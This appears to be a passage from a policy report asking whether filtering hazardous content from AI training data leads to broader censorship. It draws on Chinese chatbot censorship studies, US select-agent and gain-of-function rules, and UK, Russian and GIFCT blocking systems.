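A chatbot can fail to answer because it lacks the information, because its developer trained it to refuse, or because separate software blocked the answer. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for such software in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they tested five services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser so they could read text that a service had sent but not displayed.

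All five services relied on what Ablove and colleagues call "traditional, dated blocking strategies". One filter checked the user's question and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. Three services could also stop after searching the web but before starting an answer. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14.

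DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao's filters on questions blocked the same ones every time, including one about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Their filters on answers were much less consistent. Of the 349 cases in which a question triggered an answer filter at least once, only 29 triggered it on all five attempts, presumably because the model worded its answer differently each time.

The hidden text shows that the models often produced an answer. When Ablove and colleagues asked who leads China, Qwen sent the browser a correct reply naming Xi Jinping, but the page displayed a warning about inappropriate content instead. DeepSeek and Qwen typically sent nearly all of an answer before removing it.

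This is output filtering, and Chinese companies already had plenty of experience with it. Ablove and colleagues note that firms such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance had spent years combining keyword filters, algorithms and human reviewers on their older products. An earlier Chinese version of Skype and the messaging service WeChat both filtered messages by keyword. Companies with that experience did not need the example of a bioweapons classifier to learn how to block questions about Tiananmen.

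### What stays inside the model

DeepSeek's R1 model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the two can be compared. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. It returned an error message or a blank reply on only 12 topics (1.9 per cent). On another 72 (about 11 per cent), its reasoning addressed the subject but its answer contained none of the key words in the question. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

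Repeating a key word is weak evidence of knowledge, since the model could have copied it from the question. Qiu and colleagues therefore gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, had it write the answer that should have followed, and compared that with R1's actual answer. R1's answers tended to omit references to transparency, government accountability and public mobilisation, and sometimes added language close to state propaganda. Much of the omitted material was in R1's own reasoning, so it must have been available when R1 wrote its answer.

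Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for signs of censorship in a model's internal activity. They trained a second model to imitate a suspect model's activity on ordinary prompts, then ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models' activity still differed. For a small Qwen model, the ranking scored 0.54 at placing politically sensitive groups near the top, where 1 is perfect and random ordering scores about 0.16. The result is tentative because only two groups counted as relevant, but it suggests that the model processes those subjects in an unusual way. That would be surprising if its developer had never shown it anything about them.

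The evidence from DeepSeek and Qwen suggests that a good deal of forbidden knowledge remains in the models' parameters, even though the rules require companies to filter it out of the training data. The pass rates help explain why, since a collection of one billion documents that is 98 per cent clean may still contain 20 million that break the rules. Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to exclude all objectionable content from data on the scale these models need.

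At least one large Chinese company has also wanted to filter less in pretraining, where hazard researchers' methods would be most useful to a censor. Bit Wise quotes an April 2024 article from Alibaba which argued that regulators should avoid excessive control of training data and rely more on restricting outputs. Alibaba's reasons were that developers need room to improve their models and were already short of good text.

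However, output filters don't explain every gap. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left the Chinese web with little material on subjects such as protests. Some of the false answers they recorded may therefore reflect missing training data, because censors had deleted relevant posts years earlier.

### Learning from state media

A government can also influence a model by supplying the text it learns from. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied this in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026). They gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Then they searched for long passages that matched these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text used to train language models.

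About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, from about 3 to 24 per cent depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The official wording had mostly spread through other websites, so a developer who blocked the official sites would miss most of it.

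To see how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 per cent of the time.

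Commercial models show a similar pattern. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, a Fortune article on the research, reports that GPT-4o's answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its answer in English 84 per cent of the time. For Claude Opus, the figure was 88 per cent. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments with little press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues accept that each result has other possible explanations, such as differences in what ordinary Chinese and English writers think, and base their conclusion on the six studies together.

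The tests of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since tried newer models and found that they complete distinctive phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the older ones. That suggests the newer models have memorised more official text, though it doesn't measure how much the opinions in their answers have shifted.

The Chinese government influenced American models, which it does not regulate, without anyone filtering a model. It did so by putting large amounts of its own text on the web and removing its critics' text. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional. A developer who wanted to undo this influence might have to build a political filter that recognises scripted news wherever someone has copied it.

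### What hazard filtering could have contributed

China provides strong evidence that people reuse censorship machinery. The CAC extended its authority from websites to chatbots, TC260 borrowed definitions from internet rules, and companies applied their old blocking methods to a new product. This is a cost-lowering slope of the sort Volokh describes, but it began with control of news and online discussion, not with hazard filtering. In the threshold model, the Chinese government valued removing political content so highly, and had already built so much of the machinery, that a cheaper filter could hardly have changed its decision.

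China would almost certainly have censored its chatbots even if every developer in the world had refused to filter virology, so hazard filtering seems to have added close to nothing to the probability of censorship there. This conclusion does not apply to actors with only a moderate interest in removing content.

Broader AI safety research may have contributed more than hazard filtering, because refusal training works on questions about dissidents as well as bombs. The Chinese standard recommends further training on examples that people have labelled for safety. But refusal training always had uses beyond preventing mass-casualty weapons. Ablove and colleagues argue that it is too unreliable to satisfy Chinese law by itself, which is why the services add older kinds of filter around the model.

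Critics can reply that even if China didn't need hazard filtering, better filtering methods could make its censorship more thorough. At present, someone who downloads an open-weight Chinese model avoids the filters on the company's own chatbot, and the model may still contain the information those filters block. If Chinese developers removed that information from the model itself, perhaps with Rathi and Radford's token-level filtering, few users would take the trouble to restore it.

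The limit on over-refusal strengthens this reply. A company must block at least 95 per cent of forbidden questions while refusing no more than 5 per cent of permitted ones, many of which concern the same history and institutions. That is difficult with crude keyword lists, so the rules give Chinese companies a reason to want the more accurate classifiers that worry Ball and Hackemann.

A Chinese developer would want to limit this filtering, however. The rules require a model to describe China's political system and history in approved terms, and a model trained without any text about a contested event would be poorly prepared to give the official account of it. Filtering would probably also be a poor way to make a chatbot patriotic, and the Llama experiment suggests that adding official text does that more directly. Thoroughly removing famous events would also mean losing some of the training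 data the company says it needs.

Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, may provide an early test of whether hazard filtering leads to deeper political censorship. Kimi was already blocking political questions by March 2025, the year before Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the pretraining text of a new model. There is no sign that Moonshot has since used the cyber filter for politics. But the company now has experience removing a technical subject from a large model, and because it publishes the model's weights, researchers could check whether later versions lose their knowledge of Tiananmen while keeping the history around it. If they did, and Moonshot had used the same software to filter both subjects, critics would have their first good example of a hazard filter deepening Chinese censorship.

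## Do official lists of dangerous biology keep growing?

China censored politics first and has barely regulated weapons knowledge, whereas US officials began with weapons. They have kept a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, since the 1990s, which is long enough to see whether restrictions on hazardous biology spread once a government has them.

The list has become shorter since 2002, but the rules on dangerous biology now cover many more activities and carry heavier penalties. Counting entries is therefore only a partial measure of regulation, because officials can also restrict more of what people do with an agent already on the list.

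### How the list grew and then shrank

In 1995 a former member of Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, obtained plague bacteria by mail order. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* traces the federal list of dangerous agents to this episode. At the time, laboratories could send one another human pathogens without registering with the government or reporting the transfer. Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the most threatening agents and register the laboratories that transferred them. According to the National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), this was the first attempt to regulate biological agents by list.

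The 1996 law covered only transfers. In October 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax, and five people died. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended the rules to possession and use, required security measures, and gave the Department of Agriculture (USDA) similar powers over threats to animals and plants. The FBI began vetting people who wanted access. Anderson's *Deadly Selections* puts the number of select agents after the attacks at more than 80.

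In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to rank the riskiest agents and consider shortening the list. Two years later they removed 19 agents and added three, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Select Agent Program*. They also put 13 into a new top category, Tier 1. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper on the select agent rules, explains that laboratories with Tier 1 agents must assess each worker's suitability before granting access, install intrusion detection and hold yearly briefings on insider threats.

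| Year | Change to the list | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | First list | Registration for transfers |
| 2002 | More than 80 agents | Possession and use covered, with security checks |
| 2012 | 19 removed, 3 added | Extra security for 13 Tier 1 agents |
| 2021 | Hybrids of two SARS viruses added | None |
| 2024 | 5 removed | Nipah virus moved to Tier 1 |

In February 2026, the part of the list that only HHS regulates had 36 numbered entries, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. The number of entries is only a rough measure of how much the list covers, because some entries cover whole groups of organisms. In 2024, HHS replaced "Ebola virus" with the genus *Ebolavirus*. If taxonomists assign a newly discovered virus to that genus, it becomes a select agent without anybody adding an entry.

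### How agents leave the list

HHS and USDA must review and republish their lists at least every two years. For human pathogens, HHS must consider the harm to health, how contagious the agent is, whether treatments and vaccines exist, and anything else it thinks appropriate. Since 2018, USDA has also had to consider whether listing an agent would hold back research on the disease, and whether the harm to research would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off.

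The most recent review took nearly five years. In March 2020 HHS asked for comments on removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect cattle, bison and sometimes people, from its list. It received 335, of which 325 supported removing at least one species and two favored keeping all three. An advisory committee finished its meetings that December, but HHS did not formally propose the removals until January 2024, and they took effect in January 2025. HHS explained in the final rule, the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), that brucellosis seldom kills people, rarely spreads between them and responds to treatment.

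USDA removed the same three species, along with a plant pathogen and the virus that causes African horse sickness. One commenter objected that the virus kills many of the horses it infects and that no vaccine was available in the United States. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service replied in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) that the law covers more than whether a disease is deadly. Officials also have to judge whether anyone is likely to use it as a weapon, and this virus is hard to spread because it needs insects to carry it. The agency was keeping the list to its original purpose rather than widening its scope.

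Adding an agent can be much quicker than removing one. HHS listed laboratory-made hybrids of the original SARS virus and the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and the restriction was in force for 16 months before the final rule setting out its reasons followed in March 2023. An almost unopposed removal took close to five years. Two cases are thin evidence, but this difference in speed would tend to make the lists grow.

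Some agents stay under strict rules because a narrower rule would be hard to administer. HHS agreed that the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin did not meet the standard for Tier 1, but kept them there because the toxin belongs in Tier 1 and separate rules would confuse laboratories and inspectors. HHS also considered narrowing the entry for monkeypox virus to the more dangerous of its two main variants. It kept the broader entry partly because common tests cannot distinguish the variants, so a sample of unknown type counts as a select agent. A blocklist makes the same sort of error when it deletes ordinary biology that it cannot distinguish from the dangerous kind. Both HHS decisions are what one would expect from Volokh's argument about administrative costs.

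The review also included a small example of a cost-lowering slope, in which one rule makes the next less expensive to adopt. HHS moved Nipah virus to Tier 1 although nine of the ten people who commented on the idea opposed it. Its main reasons were that the virus spreads between people and kills an estimated 40 to 100 per cent of those it infects. But HHS also noted that every laboratory registered for Nipah already had the extra security, because each held other Tier 1 agents. The stricter rule therefore added almost no cost.

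HHS decided against other expansions. It declined to list four hantaviruses, which seldom spread directly from person to person and are hard to grow in a laboratory. One commenter asked why the list left out H2N2, the type of influenza that caused the 1957 pandemic, and another wanted oversight of more of the genetic material that could be used to build a listed agent. HHS made no change in either case, though it promised to study the second issue.

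### From germs to experiments

The select agent rules control physical materials. Separate policies cover dual-use research of concern, meaning research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) applied to research that the government funded or carried out. It covered only seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

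All 15 were already on the select agent list. Officials had drawn up that list to control who could obtain dangerous germs, and now used part of it to decide which experiments to examine. If an experiment looked too risky, an agency could ask the scientists to leave details out of a published paper, classify the research or withdraw funding. A list of materials had therefore helped the government restrict information, which is the kind of reuse critics predict, although the information still concerned 15 of the most dangerous agents known.

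The government widened the policy in May 2024 and combined it with separate guidance on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The new version added the select agent list and raised the number of worrying experimental outcomes to nine, according to a summary by Texas Tech University. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens more dangerous properties, and called for a new policy. He also called for a strategy to govern research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

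The replacement, the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared in July 2026.

| | 2012 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | 15 | Any harmful biological agent |
| Kinds of experiment | 7 | 7, in nearly the same words |
| Usual response | Review the work and reduce its risks | Refuse federal funding |
| Penalty | Loss of the project's funding | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility |
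| Privately funded work | Not covered | Institutions with federal life-science funding must report it |

Officials dropped the agent list. A biological agent now means any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or equipment, or damage natural resources. An experiment is banned if it has a substantial risk of producing one of the seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Those consequences can include the spread of dangerous information. Work that might meet the definition needs approval from a new independent review body.

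Some of the seven outcomes are also defined more broadly than before. In 2012 an experiment that weakened a vaccine's protection counted only if it had no "clinical or agricultural justification". The 2026 wording omits that exception, although reviewers are instructed in a footnote to weigh any contribution to medical treatments. Recreating any extinct pathogen now counts, whereas previously the pathogen had to be one of the 15.

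The largest expansion here came when officials replaced the list with a general description of risk, whereas critics of hazard filtering tend to imagine the list getting longer. One argument for this change is that a list cannot include an engineered organism that nobody has made yet. In the select agent review, one commenter urged HHS to move to a risk-based system for that reason, and HHS answered that the law requires it to keep a list. No law required the 2012 policy, so a later administration could replace it without asking Congress.

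The penalties have grown too. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* found that, among federal laws on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, only the select agent programme carried enforceable legal penalties. Under the 2026 policy, a university whose scientist fails to report dangerous work can lose its current grants and become ineligible for new life-science funding for five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare their work is not dangerous.

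One part of the 2026 policy goes beyond biological hazards. It bans federal funding for any life-science research in a "country of concern", even a study of crop yields, and for research abroad by foreign institutions or individuals that officials have listed. Its stated aims include economic security. This is the best example in the American record of restrictions on dangerous biology expanding to other research. It is weaker evidence that those restrictions caused the expansion, because the government already had policies on research ties with rival countries and could have tightened those instead.

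The same officials decided not to extend the ban to AI. Purely computational research, including developing models that design new biological agents, can still receive funding unless it involves one of the listed foreign entities. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor the subject.

In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) also proposed broadening its laboratory safety rules. The existing rules apply to institutions that work with engineered genetic material. The draft would extend them to work with toxins and with natural pathogens that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents the change as a way to cover every biohazard while cutting paperwork for low-risk research.

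Federal agencies had until mid-November 2026 to explain how they would apply the gain-of-function ban. NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already paused would stay paused until its own requirements were ready.

### Effects on research

The Federal Select Agent Program (2023) provides the most complete figures on select agent work. At the end of 2003, 521 institutions were registered to work with select agents. The number fell to 327 by the end of 2013 and 234 by the end of 2022, a drop of 55 per cent from 2003. Over roughly the same period, the number of people approved to handle the agents rose from 7,636 to 8,516, so the average per institution rose from about 15 to 36.

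These figures suggest that the work became concentrated in fewer places, but they do not show how much the regulations contributed. Some institutions may have given up the work because compliance was expensive. Others would have left the register because officials removed the only agents they held from the list. Measuring the regulations' effect would require comparing this work with research on similar germs that were never listed.

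The evidence on *Brucella* is more specific but comes mostly from people who wanted it off the list. Scientists, ranchers and state veterinarians told HHS that the rules had slowed work on vaccines and diagnostic tests, and that fewer people were entering the field. USDA agreed that the rules burdened researchers. Neither department published a count of papers or scientists before and after the listing. If research on *Brucella* grows faster after its removal than research on comparable bacteria that are still on the list, the complaints will look well founded.

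The gain-of-function order had a more visible effect. Officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the reaction to the new policy. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd disease to dominate a list of research that might start a catastrophe. Officials also stopped some antibody studies not directly connected to a pathogen. These look like false positives, and they came from people applying a broad definition under pressure to act.

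Huxiu also quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as warning that the 2026 policy could turn out too lax or too severe. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected to the breadth of the categories. It is too early to measure any chilling effect, and a count of paused projects would miss those that scientists never propose because they expect trouble.

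Despite these drawbacks, the programme reports no confirmed theft of a select agent from a registered laboratory since 2003, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules. Only three of almost 3,600 reports of possible releases led to a worker falling ill, one of them from a *Brucella* species that has since been removed from the list.

### Tiers for biological data

The select agent rules cover germs and the dual-use policies cover experiments. Some scientists now also want to restrict the data that AI models learn from. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls after a 2025 meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) discussed the idea in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. Bloomfield and several of the same co-authors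 propose the most detailed version, which has five data levels.

The data levels have more in common with the dual-use policies than with the select agent list. The strictest levels cover viruses, chosen by family and by what scientists have done to them, and the dual-use policies have singled out similar alterations since 2012. Tier 1 of the select agent list, by contrast, includes the bacterium that causes plague. So the proposal draws on an existing idea of dangerous research but would apply it to a narrower range of organisms than the 2026 policy does.

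*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, instead sorts AI tools by how much harm they could do. It would grant access to users who can show a legitimate purpose. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, considers it an open question whether controls on data can cover only human pathogens or will have to cover much more of biology.

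If controls cannot be limited to human pathogens, their supporters will have a sound technical reason to ask for broader ones, though only within biology. Such a request would meet resistance. Axios points out that the White House is promoting the Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI systems on huge scientific datasets, and a government that wants more data for its models has a reason to keep restrictions narrow.

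### A public list and a private classifier

The removals are good evidence that a list of hazards can shrink. Officials took at least 24 agents off the select agent list in 2012 and 2024, far more than they added in the revisions described here. But the removals depended on conditions that a developer's filter lacks. Anyone could read the list. Ranchers and veterinarians knew that it was making their work harder, the law gave them a regular opportunity to say so, and officials had to answer their arguments in public. Even then, removing *Brucella* took nearly five years. No law requires a developer to reconsider what it has filtered out.

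The 2026 policy more closely resembles a classifier like the one Chen and colleagues prompted with a written "constitution", because the new review body will also judge each case against a general definition. Such a definition can cover dangers that nobody thought to list. It also relies more on the judgement of whoever applies it, and the tuberculosis projects suggest that this judgement can be badly wrong.

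The record gives mixed support to the claim that one restriction causes the next. The stronger 2002 programme built on the 1996 one, the 2012 policy took its agents from the select agent list, and the 2026 ban took most of its wording from the 2012 policy. But the main expansions followed alarming events. Congress acted after a mail-order purchase of plague bacteria and again after the anthrax letters, and the COVID-19 pandemic intensified the worries behind the 2025 order. Each event would probably have led to some kind of crackdown even without an earlier list. The older rules made the new ones quicker to write and influenced what they covered.

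Officials did not use any of these revisions of the select agent list to restrict political, religious or commercially inconvenient material. This offers limited reassurance, because the list covers only germs and toxins. Suppressing a political pamphlet would have required a different law and agency. A developer's classifier, by contrast, already screens pamphlets along with everything else in the pretraining data to check whether they are virology.

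## What happened to internet filters built for one kind of content

An internet filter is more like a developer's classifier than a list of germs is, because it checks all kinds of traffic for the few items it is meant to stop. Some of these filters have run for more than a decade, long enough to see whether people found other uses for them. In both Britain and Russia, blocking began with child protection and spread to other subjects. Russia was blocking political content within 14 months. British courts have so far extended blocking to piracy, counterfeit goods and illegal medicines.

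### How a filter for abuse images came to block pirated films

BT, one of Britain's main internet providers, launched Cleanfeed in 2004 to stop its customers from reaching images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that tracks down such images, supplies the list of web addresses to block. It encrypts the list and updates it twice a day, according to the High Court's 2014 ruling in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*.

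Light Blue Touchpaper, a computer security blog, explains that BT's Cleanfeed system diverts any request going to a computer that hosts something on BT's list. A second machine then checks the exact address and blocks it only if it is listed, so BT can block one page without blocking everything else on the same computer. Nothing in this design is specific to child abuse, so Cleanfeed will block any address that BT puts on the list.

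In 2011 six film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find pirated films. The studios had won a case against the original Newzbin, but the site had reappeared abroad under unknown operators. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reprints the order they wanted, which BT could comply with simply by using Cleanfeed. BT objected that the order would require general monitoring of its network, which European law forbids, and that the law did not clearly provide for such an order. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judge, Mr Justice Arnold, rejected both arguments.

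IPKat's *Son of NewzBin* (2011), a post on an intellectual property blog, quotes some of Arnold's reasons. He called the order "a narrow and targeted one" and expected the cost to BT to be "modest and proportionate". That October he gave BT 14 days to start blocking and told it to pay for the work. BT estimated that this would cost about £5,000 at the start and £100 each time the studios notified it of another address, according to MarkJ's *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days to Block the Newzbin2* (2011). BT had spent a six-figure sum buying Cleanfeed and as much again on renewals and upgrades.

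A published case summary, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, states more bluntly than the passages IPKat quotes that BT had "proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems" and could not now deny that ability. A publisher's lawyer might one day make the same argument against an AI developer that advertises how cleanly it removed virology from a model.

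### Would it have happened without Cleanfeed?

Cleanfeed made the order cheaper to carry out, but the legal power behind the order was older. The studios relied on a section that the government had added to copyright law in 2003 to carry out a 2001 European directive. Lawmakers had therefore thought of making internet providers act against piracy before Cleanfeed existed.

By 2014 Britain's five largest internet providers were all blocking both the IWF's list and pirate sites, but only BT and Virgin blocked pirate sites with the systems they used for child-abuse material. Sky had spent a six-figure sum on a new system that blocked only pirate sites. TalkTalk used one it had bought for parental controls, and EE paid BT to run a separate service.

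Copyright blocking therefore did not technically require a filter for abuse images. But if BT had faced Sky's bill instead of £5,000, Arnold might not have called the cost modest. This was also the test case on which the studios planned to base their claims against everyone else. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had advised in 2011 that blocking could help only if it was predictable, cheap and quick. Cleanfeed probably led to copyright blocking sooner and made the first case easier to win, though some form of copyright blocking would likely have come anyway.

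### From films to watches and medicines

In 2014 Richemont, the luxury group that owns Cartier and Montblanc, asked the court to order internet providers to block six websites selling counterfeits. A statute provided for such orders in copyright cases, but none covered counterfeits, so Arnold relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions. He observed that the providers already had the technology and had made much of the investment for other reasons, particularly to block the IWF's list or offer parental controls. The cost to each provider of carrying out one more order was therefore "relatively small".

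The providers replied that the total cost mattered more than the cost of any single order. Richemont alone had identified about 239,000 potentially infringing sites and confirmed some 46,000 of them. Arnold admitted to "considerable concern" about this but granted the orders. He thought the expense of gathering evidence and going to court would restrain trade mark owners, though he could not predict by how much.

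The figures in his ruling show how far that restraint depended on legal procedure. Rights-holders paid about £14,000 per site for an unopposed copyright application, plus £3,600 a year to monitor each blocked site. Once the providers had their blocking systems, carrying out an order cost them much less. Sky's cost was a few hundred pounds.

In 2018 the UK Supreme Court shifted the reasonable costs of the blocking itself from internet providers to rights-holders. The judges reasoned in *Cartier International AG and others (Respondents) v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018) that the providers had done nothing unlawful and that rights-holders seek blocks in their own commercial interest. In July 2019 TorrentFreak's *UK Pirate Site Blocking Requests Have Stopped, For Now* suggested that expense might be one reason for a lull in new requests, but it cited application and monitoring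 costs, which rights-holders were already paying before the ruling.

UK site blocking picked up again after a lull. ISPreview's *Rights Holders Gain More Control to Block UK Access to Internet Piracy* (2026) reports that hundreds of sites are blocked, or thousands counting their mirrors and proxies. They include Sci-Hub, which offers free copies of scientific papers. Blocking began with abuse images, and copyright blocks now keep some British readers from scientific papers.

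Blocking next extended to medicines in October 2025, when a judge ordered providers to block four sites selling counterfeit and unlicensed versions of Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drugs, among other medicines. He gave his reasons in the High Court judgment *Novo Nordisk A/S & Anor v British Telecommunications & Ors* (2026). He accepted that "any form of civil or criminal wrongdoing will suffice" for such an order, and that the providers could use their existing systems at Novo Nordisk's expense.

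Novo Nordisk then found more than 130 other sites and did not want to return to court for each one. In June, the High Court (2026) granted an order that lets the company decide for itself whether a site meets a confidential set of criteria and requires the providers to block the sites it names. Some combinations of the criteria involve only breaches of medicines law, not the company's trade marks.

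The judge, Mr Justice Adam Johnson, was sceptical at first. He worried about letting a company act as "a form of private enforcement agency" under rules its targets could not see. He agreed mainly because the medicines regulator supported the scheme and had struggled to shut the sites down itself, but also because he thought the company could check sites carefully. In its account of the case, *High Court Grants Novel ‘Dynamic Blocking’ Order to Combat Online Sales* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis doubts that judges will readily allow the same elsewhere, since breaches may be less clear-cut or less harmful.

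Film studios had won a comparable "omnibus" order a month earlier. The Motion Picture Association (2026) describes it as a quicker way to pursue proven pirates when they change names or addresses. The order lasts six months, and the studios must report to the court on how they use it. Both orders remove much of the legal expense that Arnold had expected to keep the numbers down.

Providers have opposed the orders less as the orders have become more common. BT fought the case in 2011, and all five providers fought Richemont in 2014, when the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, also made submissions. By then the providers had stopped opposing copyright orders, and judges were granting most of them without a hearing. No provider appeared at either Novo Nordisk hearing. Volokh expected something like this to happen when each step is so close to the last that it hardly seems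 worth contesting.

To get a British blocking order, an applicant must still show that somebody is using the site to break the law, and a company relying on a criminal offence must show that the offence harms it. A lawful opposition newspaper would not qualify. A reader commenting on IPKat's post in 2011 warned that a government could use Cleanfeed to hide its shortcomings or hinder political resistance, but none of the court orders described here did that.

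Parliament has since created another route to blocking. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can ask a court to restrict access to an online service that fails in its safety duties if lesser measures would probably not prevent significant harm. Ofcom's first investigation under the Act concerned a suicide forum reportedly linked with more than 130 deaths in Britain. The forum has blocked British users, and Ofcom and the government are now reviewing whether Ofcom's powers, including its blocking powers, should be stronger. A discussion forum is closer to political speech than a shop selling fake watches is, although a court must still approve any block.

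### Russia's register

Russia's register of banned websites also began as a child-protection measure. A 2012 law, 139-FZ, covered sites with child pornography, information about drug use, or content that advocated suicide or described methods of it, according to WILMap's *Federal Law No. 139-FZ. ("Blacklist law")*, an entry in a Stanford University database. Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, runs the register. A decree of 26 October 2012 created it, according to Roskomnadzor's official page, *Unified Register*. The law took effect that November, and within weeks the list had gone well beyond its official purpose, according to Borogan (2012), in *RuNet*.

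One clause of the 2012 law was more useful to later censors than the law's original categories. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it required internet providers to block material in line with a separate statute, the 2006 law on information. To widen the blocking, legislators only had to amend the 2006 law, because every provider already had to follow it.

Russia's Law 398-FZ of 28 December 2013 let prosecutors have sites blocked without a court order for calls to riot, extremism or invitations to unauthorised protests. The material went into another register, also run by Roskomnadzor. The page for that register, *The Unified Register*, lists further laws from 2017, 2019 and 2021. The 2017 law extended blocking to material from organisations the state had declared "undesirable", and the 2019 law extended it to news that officials judged false and dangerous.

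| Date | Law | Main content affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 139-FZ | Child pornography, drugs, suicide |
| December 2013 | 398-FZ | Calls to riot, extremism, unauthorised protests |
| November 2017 | 327-FZ | Material from "undesirable" organisations |
| March 2019 | 31-FZ | News that officials judged false and dangerous |

The order of events fits the slippery-slope argument and is the reverse of what happened with AI in China, where political rules came before any rules about weapons. But 14 months is a short time for a government to develop an interest in censorship. Officials may have wanted to block political content from the start and begun with child protection because few people would oppose it.

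On that reading, the children's law still helped the censors. By the time anyone had to defend blocking political sites in public, the law had given them a register, a regulator in charge of it and providers obliged to block. If legislators had rejected the law, the government would probably have found another way, but it would have had to argue for the blocking system and the political categories at the same time. Russia is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that a popular first step makes censorship easier than for the claim that it makes a government want to censor.

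### Fingerprints of terrorist material

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, keeps a shared database of hashes, which are short codes computed from images, videos and other files. Similar pictures produce similar codes, so a member can search its own platform for copies of something another member has removed, without either sharing data about its users. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023) explains that members can then review any match against their own rules.

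GIFCT's database originally covered material connected with groups on a United Nations sanctions list. After a gunman live-streamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, GIFCT began to include footage of such attacks even when the attacker belonged to no listed group. In 2021 it decided to add attackers' manifestos, terrorist publications and links to terrorist material. GIFCT explained in its report on the expansion that terrorist activity online was changing and that it wanted a larger and more varied membership.

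After these changes the list still covered only terrorism, but it expanded from footage of violence towards written argument, where a technical list is most likely to become political. The expansion was small in practice. Of the roughly 370,000 distinct items GIFCT counted in 2022, about 280,000 were images, 90,000 were videos and only 200 were texts.

Outsiders would struggle to notice a larger shift, because a hash doesn't reveal whether the original was a manifesto or a newspaper article. A working group examined the criteria for including material and proposed ways to make the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT planned to adopt the proposals during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

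GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic, TikTok and Roblox among the seven platforms that joined the forum in 2025. An AI company could in principle use the hashes to find terrorist material in its pretraining data. The hashes were made for removing users' posts, so this would be a different use, but it would still target terrorist material.

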